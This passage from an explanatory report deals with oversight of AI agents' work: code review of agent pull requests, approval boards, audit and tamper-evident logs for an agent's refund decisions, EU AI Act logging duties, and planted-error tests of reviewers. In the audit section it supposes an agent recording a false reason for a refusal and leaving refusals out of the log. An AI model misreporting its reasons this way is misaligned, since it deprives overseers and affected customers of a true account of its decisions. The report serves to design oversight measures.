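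Ram and colleagues also concluded, from the ten interviews rather than the 98 ratings, that reviewability is only weakly connected with acceptance. Developers in companies said they would send a badly presented change back for tidying and accept it later. Only one interviewee, from the Spring Framework, would reject it outright. If he expected three or four rounds of corrections, he would discard the change and fix the problem himself.

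### Whether an easy review finds the errors

The star ratings measure how easy a review felt. Nobody planted faults in the 98 changes or counted the faults that reviewers missed, so the result on tests is ambiguous. Ram and colleagues suggest that reviewers could judge these changes correctly just by reading them. Some reviewers may instead have approved faulty code without finding out that it was faulty.

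Missing a fault can make a review feel easier. Suppose the shop's agent reverses the restocking fee in a three-line change with a clear description. A developer who overlooks the error approves the change in a minute and gives it five stars. Another developer notices the error, so they have to work out what the policy should be, write a comment and check the correction, and they might give the same change three stars.

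Reviewers' ratings are reasonable evidence of how much effort a review takes but weak evidence of its accuracy. In earlier experiments, reviewers of the JPacman game rated the split change as better structured but did not find more of its defects, and people who checked a web agent's work with the improved interface were more confident in the wrong results they accepted. However, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Code that is hard to follow can therefore raise the miss rate, but that does not mean a reviewer's rating of ease can predict it.

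### What reviewers want from an AI's pull request

Rahman and three colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan published two papers in October 2026 on how people review AI-written pull requests. Both describe 239 respondents from 31 countries, with the same recruitment, exclusions and spread of experience. They evidently report the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

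The researchers collected 516 e-mail addresses of people who had reviewed code in projects that use agents, and 3,357 from other established open-source projects. They also advertised on LinkedIn. If they wrote to every address, fewer than 7% answered, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. The respondents knew the subject, though, since 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests and about half had reviewed more than 40.

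*Plausible Is Not Enough* compares each person's answers about pull requests written by people with their answers about those written mainly by AI:

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: "I can reason through the critical cases" | 28.5% | 55.2% |
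| If one part remains uncertain: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If one part remains uncertain: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If one part remains uncertain: block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests when AI wrote the code (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to treat them as sufficient. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because it may have repeated its mistake in them. However, reasoning through the critical cases takes a person's time for every change, while a computer can rerun a test thousands of times.

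Respondents also wanted to know who was responsible for the code. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% stop reviewing an AI's pull request, compared with 14.6% for a person's. When asked which two things would help most at the start of reviewing an AI's pull request, 35.6% chose a summary of what AI had generated and what a person had edited, and 33.9% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change". For people's pull requests, the figures were 11.7% and 16.3%. A clear statement of intent was still the most popular choice for AI's pull requests, at 47.7%, but this was lower than the 70.3% for people's. Part of the difference may reflect the limit of two choices, since respondents who added one of the other items had to leave something out.

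The size of a change also influenced initial trust, for 57.7% of respondents when AI wrote the change and for 45.0% when a person did. When 158 respondents explained why AI's pull requests were harder to approve, the most common reason (40.5%) was that the code did not take account of the wider project. The question was about what made approval more difficult, which encouraged complaints.

People may also not act as they say they would. In Singh's experiment, labelling the code as written by AI had no reliable effect on whether developers accepted it. Rahman and colleagues point out that their survey asked about a broader situation, in which reviewers may know the author or be able to ask questions. That could explain the difference, but respondents could also have described how carefully they would like to review rather than how carefully they do. In the repositories, projects merged more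 than two fifths of Codex's pull requests within a minute, which leaves almost no time to reason through critical cases.

### Who should bear the cost

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers the part of the questionnaire about whether an AI's pull request deserves a reviewer's time. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents had seen the number they had to review increase. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure, citing a report by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

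The survey asked how likely people were to accept various changes without further explanation if all the automatic checks passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
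| Improving performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for code that is supposed to behave exactly as before. Passing tests show only that the tested behaviour is unchanged, so the reviewer has to trust the author about the rest. Few people would accept anyone's security-sensitive code without an explanation. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned explanation by a human.

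Before starting a review of an AI's pull request, 66.5% of respondents wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. They were most likely to postpone or skip a review if the description was vague (64.9%), if the change was very large and undivided (51.0%) or if it altered behaviour without adding tests (51.0%). Description and size were also the main influences on the star ratings in 2018. The emphasis on tests is consistent with the 2018 findings too, since reviewers then also used tests to decide whether to accept a change.

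Most respondents thought that the person who submits the code should do the work of explaining, testing and dividing it. One objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of 128 people who commented on this imbalance, 60.9% said that AI use was acceptable if a person understood the result and took responsibility for it. Another 17.2% wanted to judge all code by its quality, however the author had produced it. These groups overlap because people could make several points. The paper calls the work left to the reviewer *reviewability debt*.

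The survey asked people as reviewers, so they unsurprisingly wanted submitters to do more. But extra work by submitters can also save time overall. If a submitter spends 20 minutes on an explanation and a test that shorten an hour-long review by 40 minutes, the total time falls from 60 minutes to 40. If the evidence takes 90 minutes to prepare and saves the same 40, the total rises to 110. Requiring the same evidence for every change will therefore sometimes waste time, and a third of the 171 respondents who suggested new rules wanted evidence matched to the type of change. For a database change, that might include a plan for reversing it.

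Someone who has not read the code can still write a statement of ownership, so asking the submitter a question is a better test. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-generated work without much thought, 55.6% said they would ask the person to demonstrate understanding before a review, while 12.6% would close work that looked like unedited AI output. They paid much more attention to how newcomers responded to feedback than to their GitHub profiles. An agent can also draft replies to reviewers, so this test may not work well for much longer.

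### Three classes of change

Organisations also decide in advance who must approve a change to a running system. A common scheme in IT departments has three classes:

| Class | How approval works | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it | Loading the courier's new delivery prices each month |
| Normal | Someone assesses and approves each change before it goes live | Introducing the restocking fee |
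| Emergency | A few people approve it quickly, and a fuller review follows | Switching off the fee on the night it starts overcharging customers |

For larger normal changes, many organisations consult a *change advisory board*, a group of managers, technical staff and others the change might affect. The board usually meets on a fixed schedule, and some organisations require its approval before a change can go ahead.

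For a standard change, reviewers approve the procedure rather than each change separately. One careful decision can cover hundreds of later changes, much as Anthropic's auto mode lets whole tiers of action through without a check. The approval holds only as long as each change follows the procedure. An agent that loads the new delivery prices and also tidies up the tax table has gone beyond the approved procedure. A program can detect this by comparing the files the agent touched with a list of those the procedure allows.

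### Boards, delays and failed changes

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has spent more than a decade surveying people who build and run software. In its *Accelerate* report (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as an advisory board or a senior manager. For example, if 10% of respondents without this requirement were low performers, about 26% of those with it would be.

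Part of this result is almost true by definition, because DORA's measures of performance include how long a change takes to go live and how often a team releases software. A board that meets every Thursday directly adds to the time a change takes and can make releases less frequent.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of releases that need immediate repair. One sentence in the 2019 report calls heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably an error, because the next paragraph reports the opposite and DORA's later guidance repeats that there was no evidence of a benefit.

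DORA also found support for one way boards could do harm. More approvals slow the process down, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. This fits the theory of fixed costs, because if every approval requires a form, a meeting and a week's wait, teams have a reason to submit several changes together.

However, the link between batch size and the fail rate is partly arithmetic. Suppose each of twelve changes has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. If a team releases them separately, 2% of the releases fail on average, but a single release containing all twelve has a 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% chance of failing. The fail rate rises more than tenfold, although the code and the expected number of faults are the same. Small releases still have an advantage, because a team that released one change knows where to look for the fault and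 can withdraw that change without losing the other eleven.

DORA proposes instead that a colleague review each change during development, with automatic tests to catch faults early. The board would help teams to coordinate, improve the process and weigh business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. Explaining the existing process also seems to help. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

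### Small batches and AI

To keep batches small, DORA advises dividing work so that each feature takes no more than a few days, and merging finished pieces at least once a day. Any batch that takes longer than a week to complete and check is too big. Developers can merge unfinished features safely by keeping them switched off for users, as the shop does with its new refund calculation. DORA also warns against recombining small pieces before testing or release, because this delays feedback.

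These limits are in days, which makes them a poor guide for agents. An agent that writes 5,000 lines in a morning meets the target of a few days, but its reviewer needs ten hours to read them at 500 lines an hour. DORA separately warns against huge AI-generated pull requests and says that machine-written code may take more mental effort per line to review, but it gives no maximum number of lines.

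According to *AI Impact Brief*, every 25% increase in AI adoption in DORA's 2024 data was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. One explanation was that AI led developers to put more code into each change. The following summer, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more failed releases and unplanned repairs. Of the respondents, 95% relied on AI, more than 80% thought it made them more productive, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced.

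Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. In his talk *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), based on the 2025 data, he urged engineering leaders to deal with bottlenecks such as code review.

DORA calls small batches a critical countermeasure to this instability. It cites findings that small batches strengthen AI's benefit to product performance and help AI reduce friction at work. Because these outcomes are different from stability, the findings do not establish that small batches prevent AI-related failures, though the claim is plausible.

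According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI says that productivity dips for the first one to three months after adoption and then climbs. A survey that reaches many teams during the dip would underestimate the later benefit.

DX and CircleCI, which sell tools to software teams, have more recent data. *AI in engineering* (DX, 2026) puts AI's share of merged code at more than half and raises concerns about the size of pull requests and failure rates. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes more than 22 million automatic build and test runs on CircleCI's systems in August. The success rate on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. The instability of 2025 may therefore be easing, although a failed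 test run is not the same as a failed release. Most teams were still not delivering any faster. The number of runs on unfinished work on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter, as one would expect if agents start work faster than people can review it.

### How well the case for formal approval survives

Defenders of approval boards can argue that DORA has cause and effect the wrong way round. Organisations with fragile or dangerous systems have good reason to choose more control. Here is an invented example in which boards prevent a quarter of all failures, with 200 organisations that each make the same number of changes:

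| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Risky systems | 80 organisations, 15% of changes fail | 20 organisations, 20% fail |
| Simple systems | 20 organisations, 7.5% fail | 80 organisations, 10% fail |
| All systems | 13.5% fail | 12% fail |

The board reduces failures in both kinds of organisation, but organisations with boards have more failures overall because most of them run risky systems. Researchers who compared only the bottom row would find no benefit. They can adjust for risk if they measure it well, but survey respondents may not know how fragile their systems are compared with others.

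DORA itself says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding more approvals. If so, failed releases are a cause of approval boards and perhaps also a result of them, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects.

In these surveys, the same person usually describes both the approval process and the results, and someone who resents the board may remember more delays. The change fail rate also gives a wrong delivery price the same weight as a leak of every customer's address, so a board that prevents one disaster in five years could justify the time spent in its meetings while barely affecting the rate.

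Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) reached a similar conclusion to DORA, finding that the firms with the most effective change management relied on automation and had much less manual approval. But both sponsors sell automation, and as another survey, the report is open to the same objections about cause and effect. Better evidence would come from an organisation that randomly sent half of its normal changes to the board and half to a colleague, then compared the failures and the harm they caused.

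The surveys support the claim that outside approval slows delivery, but they leave open whether it makes changes safer. That makes it harder to justify keeping a board. Agents will also make it harder for a board to review every change. If the shop's agents make 30 changes a day, a two-hour weekly meeting has 48 seconds for each of the 150 changes made in a five-day week. The board would have to concentrate on a few dangerous changes and approve procedures for the rest.

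Many regulations require *separation of duties*, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that nobody controls it from start to finish. One of DORA's examples is the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* found high performers in both heavily regulated and unregulated industries, so regulation does not rule out fast delivery. DORA argues that review by a colleague can satisfy separation of duties without an approval board, provided the system records who wrote each change and who approved it.

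The author of a change is less obvious when an agent is involved. Suppose the shop's developer tells an agent to change the refund rules and then approves its pull request. The record lists the agent as author and the developer as reviewer, but one person has controlled the whole change. A second agent that follows the same developer's instructions would not add an independent check. To keep the duties separate, the shop needs approval from another person and a record of who instructed the agent.

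## Audit records: what must be kept for later review

A record of who instructed an agent is useful only if someone can still understand it when a dispute arises. Suppose a customer returns a $120 coffee machine 40 days after buying it and says it leaks. The shop gives refunds on working goods within 30 days of purchase and on faulty goods within a year. The shop's AI agent examines two photos of a crack in the water tank, concludes that the customer dropped the machine, and refuses the refund. Five months later, the customer takes the shop to small-claims court.

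Anyone approving the refusal beforehand could have asked for a third photo or stopped the agent. The judge can do neither, and the machine may be scrap by the time she reviews the case. The shop may have changed its policy or switched to a newer model, and the text the agent worked from no longer exists unless somebody saved it. If the shop asks the agent why it refused, the agent can only work out an explanation from the surviving record, like anybody else. The judge is also an outsider who doesn't know how the shop works. She has hours instead of seconds, but she can examine only what the shop kept. Long gaps also occur without a lawsuit. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover the false police tip.

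### Recording the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues took their 2021 framework from English administrative law, which courts use to review decisions by public bodies. A court generally examines whether the official reached the decision properly, not whether the decision was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on incorrect facts, and must not appear biased. Officials may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else.

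A judge can check all of this without knowing what went on in the official's head. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can likewise check much of an automated decision without understanding the model, by examining which data went in, who selected it and what people did with the output. They don't want to hold companies to the legal standards for public bodies, only to borrow the method. It divides the process into four stages, each with its own records:

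| Stage | Steps | What the shop might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why it wanted an agent to decide refunds, the supplier's contract, an assessment of which customers might lose out |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The supplier's description of the model, results of trials on past claims |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The model version and staff instructions, the photos and policy behind this refusal, the e-mail to the customer |
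| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier checks on refusals, what it gave the customer and the court |

An organization that buys its model from a supplier will not have most of the records from the second stage, so it needs a contract that gives it the right to demand them.

Keeping everything would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who receives too much may not find the part that matters. Cobbe and colleagues therefore set a test for the information. It should be:

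- *relevant* to whoever is likely to ask for it. The judge needs the photos and the refund rule, while an engineer needs the software version.
- *accurate*, which includes being complete and representative. If the customer sent two messages about the leak, the shop should keep both.
- *proportionate* to how much the reviewer needs to know. A dispute over $120 does not justify storing everything the customer ever bought.
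- *comprehensible* to that reviewer. "Refused, code R17" means nothing to a judge.

They also insist on recording what actually happens, because practice often differs from the written procedure. The shop's manual may say that a staff member looks at every refusal above $100, but only a record of this refusal can show whether anyone looked at it.

The framework gives a method for deciding what to record but leaves the format of the records to later work, so two organisations could both follow it and keep very different files. Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether reviewers reach better judgements with such records.

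### Recording one decision

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, concerns the single record that a decider makes of a single decision when issuing it. Under its definition, the record is *sufficient* if it is true and lets people do four things with no other information than the record itself and whatever it refers to: explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

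An AI agent should record its reasons when it makes a decision, because a reader cannot tell an explanation written later from an excuse. US courts follow a similar rule, judging a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The rule may be even more useful for AI agents, since a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision in seconds.

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses. Each has to pass a removal test: if a record answers the other nine, does at least one of the uses fail? For the coffee machine, the answers might be:

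| Question | Answer in the shop's record |
|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The customer says the machine is faulty and wants $120 back |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Either a defect or a fall could have caused the crack |
| What material did the decider consider? | Two photos, the order date and both messages |
| Who or what decided? | The refund agent, with no member of staff involved |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Policy 7 excludes damage by the customer, and the agent took a crack at the corner as a sign of a fall |
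| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | No refund for this order, from 3 March |
| What does the result not establish? | That the customer lied, or that the maker's guarantee is void |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | The photos show the machine that the customer bought |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | They can recount the 40 days, but may judge the crack differently |
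| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Evidence of a defect, sent to the complaints desk |

Some decisions don't need such a record. If a customer returns a working machine after 200 days, the 30-day rule settles the matter, so an ordinary log entry is enough.

The judge would probably find this table more useful than the shop's files on all four stages, because it covers the questions in her case. But nobody could tell from one record that the agent refuses twice as many claims from customers who write in French. Finding that requires comparing many decisions, which Cobbe and colleagues include in their third stage. A shop with many refusals needs both kinds of record, and the single-decision record can be part of the larger set.

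Brandes wrote the ten questions with an earlier format of his own in mind and did not test them on readers. Nobody has shown that people with such a record understand a decision better than people with an ordinary one.

### Complete, true and right

*Conformance*, as Brandes uses the term, means that a record has the required parts and that they agree with each other, which a program can check. *Adequacy* means that the answers in the record are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. *Fidelity* means that the answers are true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. The *merits* are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes may still be wrong.

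To illustrate the limits of automatic checks, Brandes made 164 faulty copies of three invented records, each with one defect. The basic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which every field that should answer the ten questions was blank. Stricter checks caught all the defects, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the result is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on real records.

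In another example, Brandes rewrote a record to hide a disagreement between the people who had judged a case, and the record passed every check. In one more example, the record was true, but the decider had applied a rule to a case the rule did not cover. That record also passed. However, a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and know where to object. The judge could find the mistake in the same way if the shop's agent had counted 400 days instead of 40.

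Real records are often inadequate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and many of these statements go into a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements, one per platform, using a language model for the first round of grading. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, but it shows that making a field mandatory does little to ensure that it contains useful information.

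### How a tamper-evident log works

The judge may also suspect that the shop rewrote its record after the customer sued. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable using a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

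Each entry in the log carries a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. With hashes shortened for illustration, the refusal could look like this:

1. The agent opens the customer's claim. The program hashes this entry and gets 7c1.
2. The agent looks at two photos. The program hashes this entry together with 7c1 and gets e40.
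3. The agent refuses the refund. The program hashes this entry together with e40 and gets 95b.

If somebody later changes "two photos" to "three photos", the second hash is no longer e40, and the third changes too. But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from that point on, so the shop has to send its latest hash to an outside timestamping service regularly. If the service received 95b at noon, a rewritten log will not produce 95b, and the judge can see that something changed. The shop can still change a new entry unnoticed until it sends the next hash, which gives it up to an hour if it sends one every hour.

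*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system that combines such a log with control over the agent. A program sits between the agent and its tools and compares every tool call with a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. For example, the shop could let the agent pay refunds up to $100 on its own and larger ones, up to $500, with a person's confirmation. The program blocks anything the mandate does not cover. No language model takes part in this decision. The tools accept connections only from the program, so the agent cannot bypass the log.

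Mandato would hash entries in batches using a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. In a batch of 1,024 entries, ten additional hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to the batch. The shop could therefore prove to the judge that its entry about the coffee machine is unaltered without showing her anything about other customers.

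### What an intact log cannot show

An unbroken chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the last deposit. If the agent refused because the customer had complained three times before, but wrote that the crack indicated a fall, the log would preserve the false reason unchanged. Scores for the legibility of a model's reasoning also do not establish whether the stated reason is the real one, because clear reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

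The shop could test the stated reason by running the same model on the same claim with photos of an undamaged machine. If the model still refuses the claim most of the time, the crack was probably not the reason. This works only if the shop kept all the inputs and can still use that version of the model.

The chain also cannot show that the log is complete, because an action that was never logged leaves no gap. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. The remedy is to compare that record with ones written by others, such as the bank's list of payments.

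Refusals are particularly easy to leave out of the audit record. Mandato logs tool calls, but an agent that refuses a refund may not call the payment tool. If it tells the customer in a chat message sent without a tool call, the log may not show that it made a decision. To record refusals, the shop would have to make the agent register each one as a separate action.

The log also does not show that an action was right. For example, a $90 refund to a fraudster would pass every check. Racioppi acknowledges that a permitted call can still be a bad idea, because a mandate limits the agent's authority but cannot supply judgement.

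### Measuring whether records work

One candidate measure is the share of an agent's actions that appear in the log. It requires an independent count, because actions missing from the log can't be counted from it. If a shop's bank paid 1,000 refunds and 990 of them appear in the log, coverage is 99%. That would be a poor result if the ten missing refunds were the largest, so the shop should also report coverage by value.

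The time it takes to verify a log is easy to measure but covers only tampering. Racioppi's evaluation plan includes both measures and three others:

| What Racioppi plans to measure | How | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Cause restarts and outages, then compare the log with the calls that reached the tools | 100% |
| Cost of verification | Have an independent program check a million entries on ordinary hardware | None given |
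| Delay | Time tool calls with and without the system | For 95% of automatic decisions, no more than 5% of the median time a tool takes |
| Human confirmation | Record how long people take to respond and how often they abandon a request | None given |
| Coverage of real needs | Count how many of the pilot users' rules a mandate can express | None given |

Racioppi had not run these tests when the paper appeared, and describes the system as under construction. The completeness target is good because a single missing entry would refute the claim that the design captures everything.

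The plan doesn't test whether people can use the log. An outsider might verify every hash and still not understand why the agent refused a claim. A third measure, the share of decisions an outsider can reconstruct correctly, would test this. The shop could choose 20 claims the agent granted and 20 it refused, hide the outcomes, and ask an outsider to work out from the records what the agent decided, under which rule and on which facts. Asking only for the outcome would be too easy, because a guess would be right half the time.

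If the outsider reconstructs 30 of the 40, the result is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The result also depends on who the outsider is, so the shop should specify what kind of outsider to use, as the US auditing standard does. A complaints handler from another company would be a sensible choice.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logging only for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and access to education, and Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, in which AI can be a safety component. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside both annexes, but the rules are a useful comparison.

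The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act does not specify which data other high-risk systems must log, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*.

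Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. A customer who sued after seven months might therefore find that the logs had been deleted.

The Act also requires human oversight. As the law firm DLA Piper summarises Article 14, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

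- understand what it can and cannot do, and interpret its output
- monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much
- disregard or override its output, or stop it

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

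These duties do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
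| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. Companies therefore still have little official detail on what a good log contains.

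*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log may show that a clerk confirmed the coffee machine refusal but not whether she opened the photos. DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides. But zero overrides in 5,000 refusals would be as ambiguous as the 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts.

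### How records change behaviour

People who know their records will be read may work more carefully, or they may put their effort into the record instead of the work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some respondents described colleagues who became more thorough.

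However, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data before an audit to fit their performance targets, then changing it back. Chappidi and colleagues say people may also, for example, delay entries, describe events favourably or falsify records, but they do not report how often any of these happened. Brandes' summary of the survey makes falsification sound more widely reported than it was.

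The survey is good evidence that evasion occurs, but weak evidence of how common it is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited the respondents through an online panel, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and people who falsify records also hide it from their colleagues. A tamper-evident log would have preserved both sets of changes around that audit if the changes passed through it. It would not help with a clerk who enters "damage by customer" for every refusal because the form requires a reason.

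Using the same records to judge staff probably makes evasion more likely. Forty-seven percent of the respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The shop could reduce the temptation by keeping refund records out of clerks' pay reviews.

### Privacy and storage

Records about an agent often contain personal information. In the survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, but only 18% were concerned that it might be reused. The shop's file on the coffee machine contains a name, an address and perhaps photos of somebody's kitchen. Keeping that file for years gives a thief or a curious employee more time to find it.

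Deleting data can make review harder. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly.

Mandato's design partly solves the problem by storing a hash in place of a sensitive value. If the shop later produces the customer's address, an auditor can check it against the hash. A plain hash protects poorly against guessing. For example, a century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all in under a second. Adding a secret random number to the value before hashing prevents this.

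Storage can also become a burden. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. How much storage a shop needs depends mainly on what it saves. If its agents take 10,000 actions a day and each text entry is 20 kilobytes, six months of entries need about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Adding a one-megabyte screenshot to each entry would take another 1.8 terabytes.

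Reading the log would cost far more, because six months of entries come to about 1.8 million, and a person spending one minute on each would need roughly 15 years of full-time work. The shop would do better to keep brief entries for routine actions and write full decision records only for disputed or doubtful cases, such as the cracked water tank.

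## Measuring reviewability with planted errors

An audit record lists what reviewers approved, but not which errors they missed. A team can measure its miss rate by putting known errors into real work and counting how many its reviewers miss. The same test can show whether splitting an agent's work, or describing it differently, is worth the extra time.

### A test the shop could run

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its agent should deliver each job as one pull request or as several small ones with explanations. It could proceed as follows:

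1. Choose 40 jobs that the agent finished months ago and that have caused no trouble since.
2. Make a copy of each job and plant one error in it. Use several kinds, such as a reversed condition, a forgotten case, an edit nobody authorised, a false description, and a fault that appears only when two parts run together.
3. Prepare the sound and faulty copies in both forms, which gives four versions of every job.
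4. Put eight developers of similar experience into four groups of two. Everyone works alone and reviews all 40 jobs in random order, but each group gets a different version of each job. Everyone sees ten jobs in each version.
5. Allow 15 minutes per job. Ask whether the developer would accept the work, where any error is, and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 7.

This takes 80 hours of reviewing and produces 320 decisions, 80 for each combination of form and soundness. No reviewer sees the same job twice, so none can recognise an error from an earlier version. Using 40 jobs also makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of any one job. The experiment with the game JPacman planted three defects in a single change, so its result may depend on that change.

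A rejection should count as finding the planted error only if the reviewer points to that error. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave AI reviewers 265 code changes with a known security flaw, along with a repaired version of each. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, but it and three other models reported only 4% to 13% fewer problems in the repaired versions than in the flawed ones. Counting every complaint as a success would have hidden most of the difference between flawed and repaired code.

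A complaint about a copy with no planted error may still be justified, because the original work could contain an unnoticed fault. Two people who did not take part in the test should check each such complaint before counting it as a false alarm.

### Which errors to plant

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of planted errors to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that programmers add them to software before testing it. Suppose testers find 18 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers found about 90% of the real errors, so there were about 10 in total and one remains.

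Musa and others objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers in this example found only 45% of the real errors, there were 20 in total and 11 remain. Easy planted errors would also spoil the shop's comparison, because developers might find nearly all of them in either form.

Real mistakes are therefore better material than invented ones. Briand and colleagues used data from reviews of requirements documents at a NASA centre. Before the reviews, the researchers put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. Its writers had made these defects while drafting it, or engineers had discovered them later in development. The shop could do the same with faults that its agent made and somebody later repaired. Someone eventually found all of these errors, so the test may leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

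### Skill and suspicion

Developers can lower their miss rate simply by rejecting more work. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement with two measures, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the share of errors the reviewer finds, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and F is the false-alarm rate. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence they want before rejecting something, and a lower value means a more suspicious reviewer. The shop's test might produce these results:

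| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pull request | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Several, if developers become more suspicious | 20% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
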